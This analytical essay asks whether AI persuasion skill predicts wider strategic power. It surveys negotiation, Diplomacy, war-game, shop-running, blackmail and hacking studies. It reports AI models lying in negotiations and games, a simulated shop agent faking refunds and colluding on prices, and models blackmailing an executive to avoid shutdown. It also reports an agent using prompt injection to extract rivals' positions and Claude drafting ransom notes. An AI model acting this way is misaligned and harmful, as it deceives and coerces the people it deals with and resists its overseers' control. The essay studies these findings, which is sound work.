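In October 2023 Sam Altman, the head of OpenAI, predicted that AI would become superhuman at persuasion well before general intelligence (Lee 2023, *ChatGPT chief warns of some 'superhuman' skills AI could develop*). If he is right, success at persuasion is weaker evidence of the other abilities on Bostrom's list, because persuasion came early for reasons that may not apply to them. Two years later Altman said on Conversations with Tyler that he was more worried about accidental persuasion by AI than about a deliberate takeover (*Sam Altman on Trust, Persuasion, and the Future of Intelligence*). Influence that nobody planned would be even weaker evidence of an AI's ability to plan.

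### What made persuasion easy

The persuasion experiments suited language models in five ways. The persuader worked entirely in text. People had already written down most of the arguments on each issue. A conversation lasted minutes, so early mistakes had little time to compound. The listener had agreed to talk and lost almost nothing by agreeing. And the researchers set the persuader's goal.

Hackenburg and colleagues found that the AI's lead over debaters also came from supplying more information faster, which helps only when the task calls for more information. Tomaino found that listeners saw the AI's position as fixed and argued less, which may also have made its task easier.

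### Bargaining

Most of these advantages also apply to bargaining. Negotiators can work by typed message, books and courses explain the tactics, an exercise is over within an hour, and each side has a goal. But the other party loses every dollar the AI gains on the price. The belief that an AI cannot change its mind might help it here, because a bargainer gains by being visibly unable to concede, as the economist Thomas Schelling pointed out in 1960. However, Tomaino's participants were discussing matters of opinion, and people with money at stake may push a machine harder.

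Binder (2026), in *Persuasion as Market Making*, gives a reason to expect the skills to go together. He argues that the easiest way to get someone to do something is to find an action that really benefits both of you and show them the evidence. An AI could be superhumanly good at spotting such actions without manipulating anyone. The policy conversations did not test this, because the listener stood to gain nothing from agreeing, but negotiation exercises do.

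*PieArena* (Zhu, Cui and colleagues, 2026) used exercises from business-school courses and measured results by the "pie", the total gain from making a deal instead of walking away. Suppose a seller has another offer of $400,000 for a building, and the buyer could get an equally good one elsewhere for $500,000. Any price in between leaves both better off, and the pie is the $100,000 difference. At a price of $440,000, the buyer gets 60 percent of it.

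In an exercise of this kind, GPT-5 bought property from MBA students who had just finished a negotiation course. It took an average of 60.3 percent of the value being divided, over 68 sessions. The students were always the sellers, and they negotiated with each other only in a different exercise, so some of GPT-5's advantage may have come from being the buyer. In a job negotiation with several issues and randomly assigned roles, the students took 53.8 percent and GPT-5 took 46.2 percent. With only 40 sessions, that difference could be due to chance. Those students had received extra coaching on this kind of negotiation just beforehand, and GPT-5 had extra software to track the discussion and plan each round.

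Negotiating over several issues also lets people increase the total value of a deal to both sides. A candidate who cares mostly about salary and a recruiter who cares mostly about the start date can both gain if each gives way on the issue they care less about. Zhu and colleagues studied 23 pairs of students negotiating a similar job offer, who achieved 87.4 percent of the largest possible total. Two copies of GPT-5 achieved 96.0 percent, and two copies of Claude Opus 4.5 achieved 80.0 percent. With the planning software, none of the 13 models did significantly worse than the students. This gives Binder some support, though a model may find it easier to reach a good deal with a copy of itself than with a stranger.

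The models also lied, according to another AI that reviewed the transcripts. Claude Sonnet 4.5's lie rate was 23.3 percent in negotiations over several issues and 50.4 percent in haggling over a price, where claims about costs or rival offers are hard to check. Models that lied more than their opponents tended to get a slightly larger share of the value being negotiated, about two percentage points more for a typical difference in lie rates.

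The largest negotiation experiments have had AI agents negotiate with each other. In *Advancing AI Negotiations*, Vaccaro, Caoson and colleagues (2025) invited 253 people from around the world to write instructions for a negotiating agent. The agents all ran on the same small model, GPT-4o-mini, and each negotiated with every other in three exercises: buying a chair, renting a property and agreeing on a job offer. This produced about 120,000 negotiations. The version of the paper later published in *PNAS* covers more than 180,000, according to MIT Sloan.

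Agents with warmer instructions reached deals more often, which earned them more points overall in the rental and job negotiations. They got less than colder agents from the deals they made, while dominant agents got more. Negotiation researchers had found much the same in people. The agent with the best overall results had instructions to prepare as textbooks recommend, by ranking its objectives, setting price limits and considering what the other side wanted. It reached agreement in 81 percent of its negotiations and ranked in the 93rd percentile for the value it claimed.

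Because the model was the same throughout, these differences came from the instructions people gave it. GPT-4o-mini's pretraining data surely included the textbook advice, but the model applied it much better when someone spelled it out. The *Levers* study found the same effect from the instruction to use information.

The agent that claimed the most value in a tournament of AIs used prompt injection, a tactic no textbook recommends. Its messages contained hidden commands that made other agents reveal their bargaining positions, and it used the answers to press for better terms. A human seller would have ignored the commands, so a high rank in such a tournament is not always evidence of influence over people.

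Stronger models get better deals from weaker ones. In Anthropic's *Project Deal*, Claude agents bought and sold employees' belongings for them, after interviewing each employee about prices and negotiating style. Anthropic ran four versions of the market in parallel. The Decoder's *Anthropic says stronger AI models cut better deals* reports that every agent was Claude Opus 4.5 in two versions, while in the other two each person had a 50 percent chance of getting Haiku 4.5, a much smaller model. VPN Central's *Claude AI Agents Closed 186 Deals in Anthropic Marketplace Experiment* reports that Opus agents sold items for $2.68 more and bought them for $2.45 less. The 186 deals were worth a little over $4,000, or about $22 each. The advantage was therefore more than a tenth of the average price, but the employees with weaker agents did not clearly notice it.

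The advantage seems to be smaller in simulated shopping, where buyers with weaker agents paid about 2 percent more, according to Stanford HAI's *The Art of the Automated Negotiation*. The same article describes an agent that was supposed to spend $500 on an iPhone but negotiated the price down from $1,000 to $900 and bought it.

Fluent language may contribute less to bargaining results than to persuasion. *When LLM Agents Negotiate* (2026), a study of bargaining between companies in a supply chain, compared agents that exchanged messages with agents that exchanged only numerical offers. Differences between developers' models persisted without the messages, so they came partly from how the models chose and judged offers. In one set of results, agents built on flagship models achieved 98.3 percent efficiency, compared with 87.7 percent for those built on the most basic models.

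Weaker models can be bad at keeping their limits secret when they bargain. In *LLM Rationalis?* (2025), several small OpenAI models playing the seller revealed the lowest price they would accept, although their instructions forbade it. Some developers avoid this problem by not letting the model decide what to offer. In *Anchor-and-Resume Concession Under Dynamic Pricing for LLM-Augmented Freight Negotiation* (2026), a program with fixed rules calculates every offer, and the language model only puts it into words.

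### Strategy

Meta divided the work in a similar way in 2022, when it built CICERO to play Diplomacy, a board game in which seven players compete for control of Europe. The players negotiate in private, then write down their moves in secret and reveal them all at once, and their promises aren't binding. The talking still happens in text, and the rules still set the goal. But a game takes hours, the other players want the AI to lose, and no one has written about the particular position on the board.

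CICERO combined a language model with a separately trained planner. On each turn, it worked roughly like this:

1. It predicted every player's likely moves from the board and the messages so far, based on records of about 40,000 games between people.
2. The planner looked for better moves for each player, given what the others would probably do, without straying too far from how people play. It judged positions using what it had learned by playing against itself.
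3. It chose CICERO's own move, and the move it would like each negotiating partner to make.
4. The language model wrote messages to fit those moves.
5. Filters removed messages that were nonsensical or would give too much away.

In 40 online games against people, CICERO scored more than twice its opponents' average and ranked in the top 10 percent of those who played more than once. The language model alone could not have done this, because the strategy came from the planner. In *More Victories, Less Cooperation* (Wongkamjan et al., 2024), people later played two dozen games with CICERO. It usually beat them, but it was worse than they were at deceiving and persuading. Unlike the models in the persuasion experiments, CICERO therefore won more through its moves than through its messages.

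By 2025 general language models could play a full game of Diplomacy without a planner or special training. Duffy and colleagues (2025) found in *Democratizing Diplomacy* that even a fairly small model could complete a game if software described the board to it clearly, although larger models played better. In an earlier series of games that Duffy ran for the media company Every, o3 won most often, largely by deceiving the other players. It once drew Claude Opus 4 away from an ally by promising a four-way draw, which the rules did not allow, and then eliminated Opus.

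These models played each other, while CICERO played experienced people, so the two sets of results cannot be compared. Beating a model that treats an impossible draw as possible shows less strategic skill than beating experienced people. The results do show that a model can plan a deception over several turns when the game rewards it, something typed conversations about policy never required.

Simulated crises have the same problem and a second one, which is that no one knows what the right decision would have been. In *AI Arms and Influence* (2026), Kenneth Payne of King's College London had GPT-5.2, Claude Sonnet 4 and Gemini 3 Flash lead rival nuclear powers in 21 games. On each turn, a model assessed the situation, predicted its rival's next step, announced its intended action and then chose an action, which could differ from the one announced. At least one side used tactical nuclear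 weapons in 95 percent of the games, and no model surrendered. GPT-5.2 was restrained in open-ended games but much more aggressive just before a known deadline.

The models in Payne's game wrote fluently about deterrence and credibility, which decades of analysis in their pretraining text cover, and they used announcements to mislead their rivals. But their opponents were again other models, and a nuclear strike in the game had no real consequences. A model may treat such a strike as just another move, as people sometimes do in board games. Payne's results are better evidence that models have absorbed strategic writing than that they would outmanoeuvre a government.

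### Running a shop

An AI managing a business has a clear goal and can do much of its work by email. Unlike a persuader, it has to keep going for months, remember what it ordered and learn what local customers will pay, which is not in any book. Some customers will also try to talk it into lowering prices.

In *Project Vend*, which started in spring 2025, Anthropic and the testing company Andon Labs had Claude Sonnet 3.7 run a small shop in Anthropic's San Francisco office for about a month. Claude chose stock, set prices and chatted with customers, and the shop lost money. When someone offered $100 for a six-pack of a Scottish soft drink that cost $15 online, Claude only said that it would keep the request in mind. Employees talked it into discount codes and free items, and it sold metal cubes for less than it had paid. One employee pointed out that a staff discount made little sense when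 almost all the customers were staff. Claude agreed and announced an end to discounts, but resumed them within days.

Later in 2025 Anthropic gave the shop newer models, better tools and a second AI as chief executive, and weeks with a loss became rare. Anthropic credited much of the improvement to procedures, such as checking costs and delivery times before quoting a price. The chief executive helped less, since it approved far more requests for lenient treatment than it refused. When *The Wall Street Journal* hosted a similar machine, reporters persuaded it to give away its stock, including a games console, and it ended more than $1,000 in the red. Adding an AI supervisor did not prevent the losses, because a reporter won an argument with it by using forged company documents.

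These failures happened because the models were persuaded, and skill at persuading others evidently does not protect a model from being persuaded itself. Developers train models to be helpful and reward them for answers people like, which makes it easier for a customer with a sad story to get a discount. A human shopkeeper also learns from losing money, while the model may no longer have access to last week's conversation.

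Andon Labs also built simulations in which the AI deals with simulated suppliers and customers. In *Vending-Bench*, Backlund and Petersson (2025) gave each model $500 and a vending machine. Claude 3.5 Sonnet finished with an average of $2,218, compared with $844 for the one person who tried the task. But its results varied greatly. In one run it mistook the machine's daily fee for a crime and tried to report it to the FBI. A harder version followed in November 2025, lasting a simulated year:

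| Model | Released | Average final balance |
|---|---|---|
| GPT-5.1 | November 2025 | $1,473 |
| Claude Sonnet 4.5 | September 2025 | $3,839 |
| Gemini 3 Pro | November 2025 | $5,478 |
| Claude Opus 4.6 | February 2026 | $8,018 |

Andon Labs estimated that a good strategy could earn about $63,000, so even the best of these models earned less than half of that. Earnings still rose steeply within a few months, and newer models have since appeared.

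Opus 4.6, instructed to do whatever it took to maximise its balance, made some of its money dishonestly. It told customers refunds were coming but did not send them, lied to suppliers about its other offers, and arranged with competitors to keep prices up. Its social knowledge earned it money, at least among simulated people who had no lawyers and did not warn each other. The people on the other side of deals in the real shop were cleverer than these simulated ones.

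### Coercion

Skill with words matters less for coercion than access to secrets. A blackmailer needs a damaging fact, a way to reach the victim and a believable threat. Once the blackmailer knows the fact, the message is short and easy to write, and novels and court reports contain plenty of examples. The victim is unwilling but may have little choice but to comply.

Anthropic's *Agentic Misalignment* (Lynch et al., 2025) tested whether models would use a secret to coerce someone. In the simulation, a model handling email at an invented company learned from the messages that an executive planned to shut it down and was having an affair. Without being told to, Claude Opus 4 and Gemini 2.5 Flash used the affair to threaten him in 96 percent of runs, GPT-4.1 and Grok 3 Beta in 80 percent, and DeepSeek-R1 in 79 percent. Instructing the models not to do such things lowered the rates, but not to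 zero.

This test comes closer than the persuasion experiments to testing a model's own aims, because the researchers did not ask for the harmful act. Critics object that the scenario was contrived, since the invented inbox contained almost nothing except the threat of shutdown and the means of preventing it, which made blackmail the most obvious way to continue the story. Lynch and colleagues acknowledged that they had deliberately limited the model's options. In one variant, they asked Claude Opus 4 to consider first whether it was in a test. It resorted to blackmail in 55.1 percent of the runs where it concluded that the situation was real and 6.5 percent of those where it concluded that it was a test. This difference is evidence against the idea that the model was only playing along, but what a model writes about its beliefs is not a reliable record of them.

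The simulation also ended when the model sent its threat, so no executive had to decide whether to give in, call the police or switch the model off at once. The 96 percent figure measures how often the model tried, and nobody has measured how often such an attempt would work.

Newer Claude models no longer show this behaviour in the test. *Teaching Claude Why*, by Kutasov and colleagues, reports a perfect score for every Claude model since Haiku 4.5, released in October 2025. Kutasov and colleagues think the behaviour originally came from internet text that portrays AI as evil and keen to preserve itself. If so, pretraining supplied a motive as well as a method, and later training could remove at least the visible behaviour. However, newer models are also better at recognising tests, and this one is famous, which makes a perfect score weaker evidence of a real change.

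Criminals have already used AI for coercion. In August 2025 Anthropic reported that someone had used Claude to break into at least 17 organisations, steal data and demand ransoms, some of them above $500,000. Claude helped decide how much to demand and wrote the ransom notes. The criminal's leverage came from the stolen data, so Claude's social knowledge was useful only after the hacking had succeeded.

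### Hacking as a contrast

Hacking shares some of persuasion's advantages. Code is text, the web is full of examples, and someone usually supplies the goal. Hacking also has a big advantage over persuasion because a computer can check the result. A developer can hide a secret on a test machine, let the model attack it and reward the model if it retrieves the secret. The model can practise millions of times without a person watching. To reward a model properly for persuasion, a developer has to find someone with an opinion, have the model talk to them and ask what they think afterwards. The reward model in the *Levers* study depended on tens of thousands of such conversations.

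Claude Mythos Preview, which Anthropic restricted to selected organisations in April 2026 because of its hacking ability, shows how quickly that ability can grow. In one of Anthropic's tests, Mythos Preview turned known flaws in the Firefox browser into working attacks 181 times, while the earlier Claude Opus 4.6 succeeded only twice in several hundred attempts. Epoch AI's review of the public evidence, *Are Mythos' cyber capabilities overhyped?* (June 2026), found a real jump in exploiting flaws, about seven months ahead of the trend, but found the practical gain in discovering new flaws less clear.

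Anthropic said that it had not trained Mythos Preview specifically to hack, and that the ability came with general improvements in coding, reasoning and working independently. Skills can therefore carry over from one task to another, but these tasks are closely related and all have results a computer can check. This example gives no reason to expect that skill in arguing about rail policy would carry over to running a railway.

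Hacking also changes the argument from persuasion to power. An AI could become good at hacking, another of Bostrom's superpowers, without the social knowledge that this argument starts from, because automatic practice can teach it what reading alone does not. The same might become true of bargaining and business. A simulated negotiation has a score and a simulated shop has a bank balance, so developers can train models on both, and the weaknesses described above may not last. It will be difficult, though, to make simulated customers as deceptive as real people such as journalists.

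### Stating the right choice and making it

The shop assistant that announced an end to discounts and then kept offering them had reached the right conclusion but failed to act on it. Schmied and colleagues (2025), in *LLMs are Greedy Agents*, measured this gap in a much simpler setting, with small Gemma 2 models from Google. The model repeatedly chooses one of several buttons, each with a different average reward. To do well, it has to press the button that has given the best rewards so far, but also try the others often enough to learn whether one is better.

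A standard rule for this gives each button a score of

average reward + √(2 ln *t* / *n*),

where *t* is the total number of presses and *n* is the number of times the model has pressed that button. Suppose button A has paid an average of 0.6 in 30 presses and button B an average of 0.5 in two. A scores 0.6 + 0.48 = 1.08 and B scores 0.5 + 1.86 = 2.36, so the model should press B, because it knows so little about it.

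The model's written reasoning was correct 87 percent of the time. But when its reasoning was correct, it still chose the button with the best results so far in 58 percent of cases, and the one it had calculated was best in 21 percent. Reinforcement learning on the model's own attempts narrowed the gap between its reasoning and its choices. This makes sense if pretraining teaches a model what a good explanation looks like, but acting on that explanation takes practice in which its choices have consequences.

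These were small models, and a gap that appears when models press buttons might not matter in a conversation. *Counterparty Modeling is Not Strategy* (Cosentino, Shekkizhar and colleagues, 2026) found a similar gap in larger models that were negotiating. Two copies of Qwen3-235B, each with private priorities, negotiated ten terms of a car sale, including price, delivery, colour and warranty. The researchers told the buyer, the seller, both or neither what mattered most to the other side, and ran 100 negotiations in each of these four conditions.

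A seller who knows this should profit from it. If the buyer badly wants a long warranty that costs the seller little, the seller can offer it in exchange for a higher price. The table shows the average result for each side, on a scale where 0 is no better than walking away and 1 is that side's ideal deal.

| Who knew the other side's priorities | Buyer's result | Seller's result | No deal |
|---|---|---|---|
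| Neither | 0.650 | 0.446 | 13% |
| Buyer | 0.666 | 0.440 | 12% |
| Seller | 0.719 | 0.402 | 22% |
| Both | 0.729 | 0.419 | 14% |

Telling the seller about the buyer helped the buyer. The buyer's gain was too large to put down to chance, though the seller's loss was small enough that it could be. By the middle of the negotiation, the models' written reasoning usually identified the other side's priorities correctly. But the seller used the information to please the buyer, giving way on what the buyer wanted without asking for much in return. The final price depended more on the first price either side mentioned than on how much each cared about price.

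Cosentino and colleagues then required each model to write down something to give and something to ask for in return before every offer. Individual offers looked more sensible, but the deals were no more efficient, and more negotiations between informed models ended without a deal. DeepSeek-R1 showed the same general pattern as Qwen3.

The result is a problem for Binder's expectation, because these models knew enough to find deals that suited them and still did not make them. In MindGames, o3 did well once it knew what was in the listener's mind, but there it needed only to find the right facts and reveal them. In the car negotiation, models also had to protect their own interests against a partner who kept making counteroffers. Models trained to be accommodating may find this harder for reasons unrelated to intelligence. GPT-5's results against business students suggest that frontier models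 have narrowed this gap, but no one has run the car negotiation on the best models of late 2026.

### Does weak influence predict other weaknesses?

Tadepalli draws a much broader conclusion from the persuasion record. AI has improved fastest at tasks with checkable results, and a central question is whether it will improve as much at "fuzzy" tasks, where success is hard to grade. There is little evidence on this because such tasks are also hard to test. He regards persuasion as a rare exception, a fuzzy task with both good experiments and evidence from real-world use. AI excels in the experiments but has had little visible effect outside them, and he takes this gap as a guide to what to expect of AI on other fuzzy tasks, including AI research.

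The obvious reply is that the campaigns' chatbots failed because of poor reach rather than a lack of skill, which fits Simon's view that attention is the bottleneck. So few voters answered the chatbots that the midterms hardly tested how persuasive the chatbots were.

The midterms can barely distinguish between the two explanations, as a rough calculation shows. Suppose the chance of seeing no effect on the results is 95 percent if AI is bad at real-world persuasion, and 90 percent if it is good at it but hardly anyone listens. A reader who started with equal odds should move only from 50 to about 51 percent in favour of "bad" (0.95 / (0.95 + 0.90)). If half the electorate had held long conversations with the chatbots, a good persuader would have had perhaps a 10 percent chance of producing no visible effect, and seeing none would move the reader to about 90 percent (0.95 / (0.95 + 0.10)).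 The figures are invented, but the difference between the cases does not depend much on their exact values.

Tadepalli could answer that getting attention is part of persuasion, as it is in Linch's broad definition. A canvasser who argues very well but never gets invited in is a bad canvasser. On this view, the experiments measured the part of the job that is easy to set up in a laboratory, and AI may be much worse at the rest. The shops fit this pattern, since simulated businesses made money while a real one was giving away its stock to reporters.

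That is a good reason to distrust any test that leaves out the awkward parts of a job, but we can't infer from it which parts of another job will be awkward. A campaign chatbot fails mainly because strangers ignore it. An AI doing laboratory research does not have that problem, because the researchers who gave it the task are waiting to read the answer. It is more likely to struggle with choosing worthwhile questions and noticing its own mistakes, and the fact that voters delete text messages is not evidence about either. A negotiator also starts with someone who has come to make a deal. For these tasks, the car negotiations and the failed shops are better guides than the midterms, because the AI had everyone's attention and still made bad decisions.
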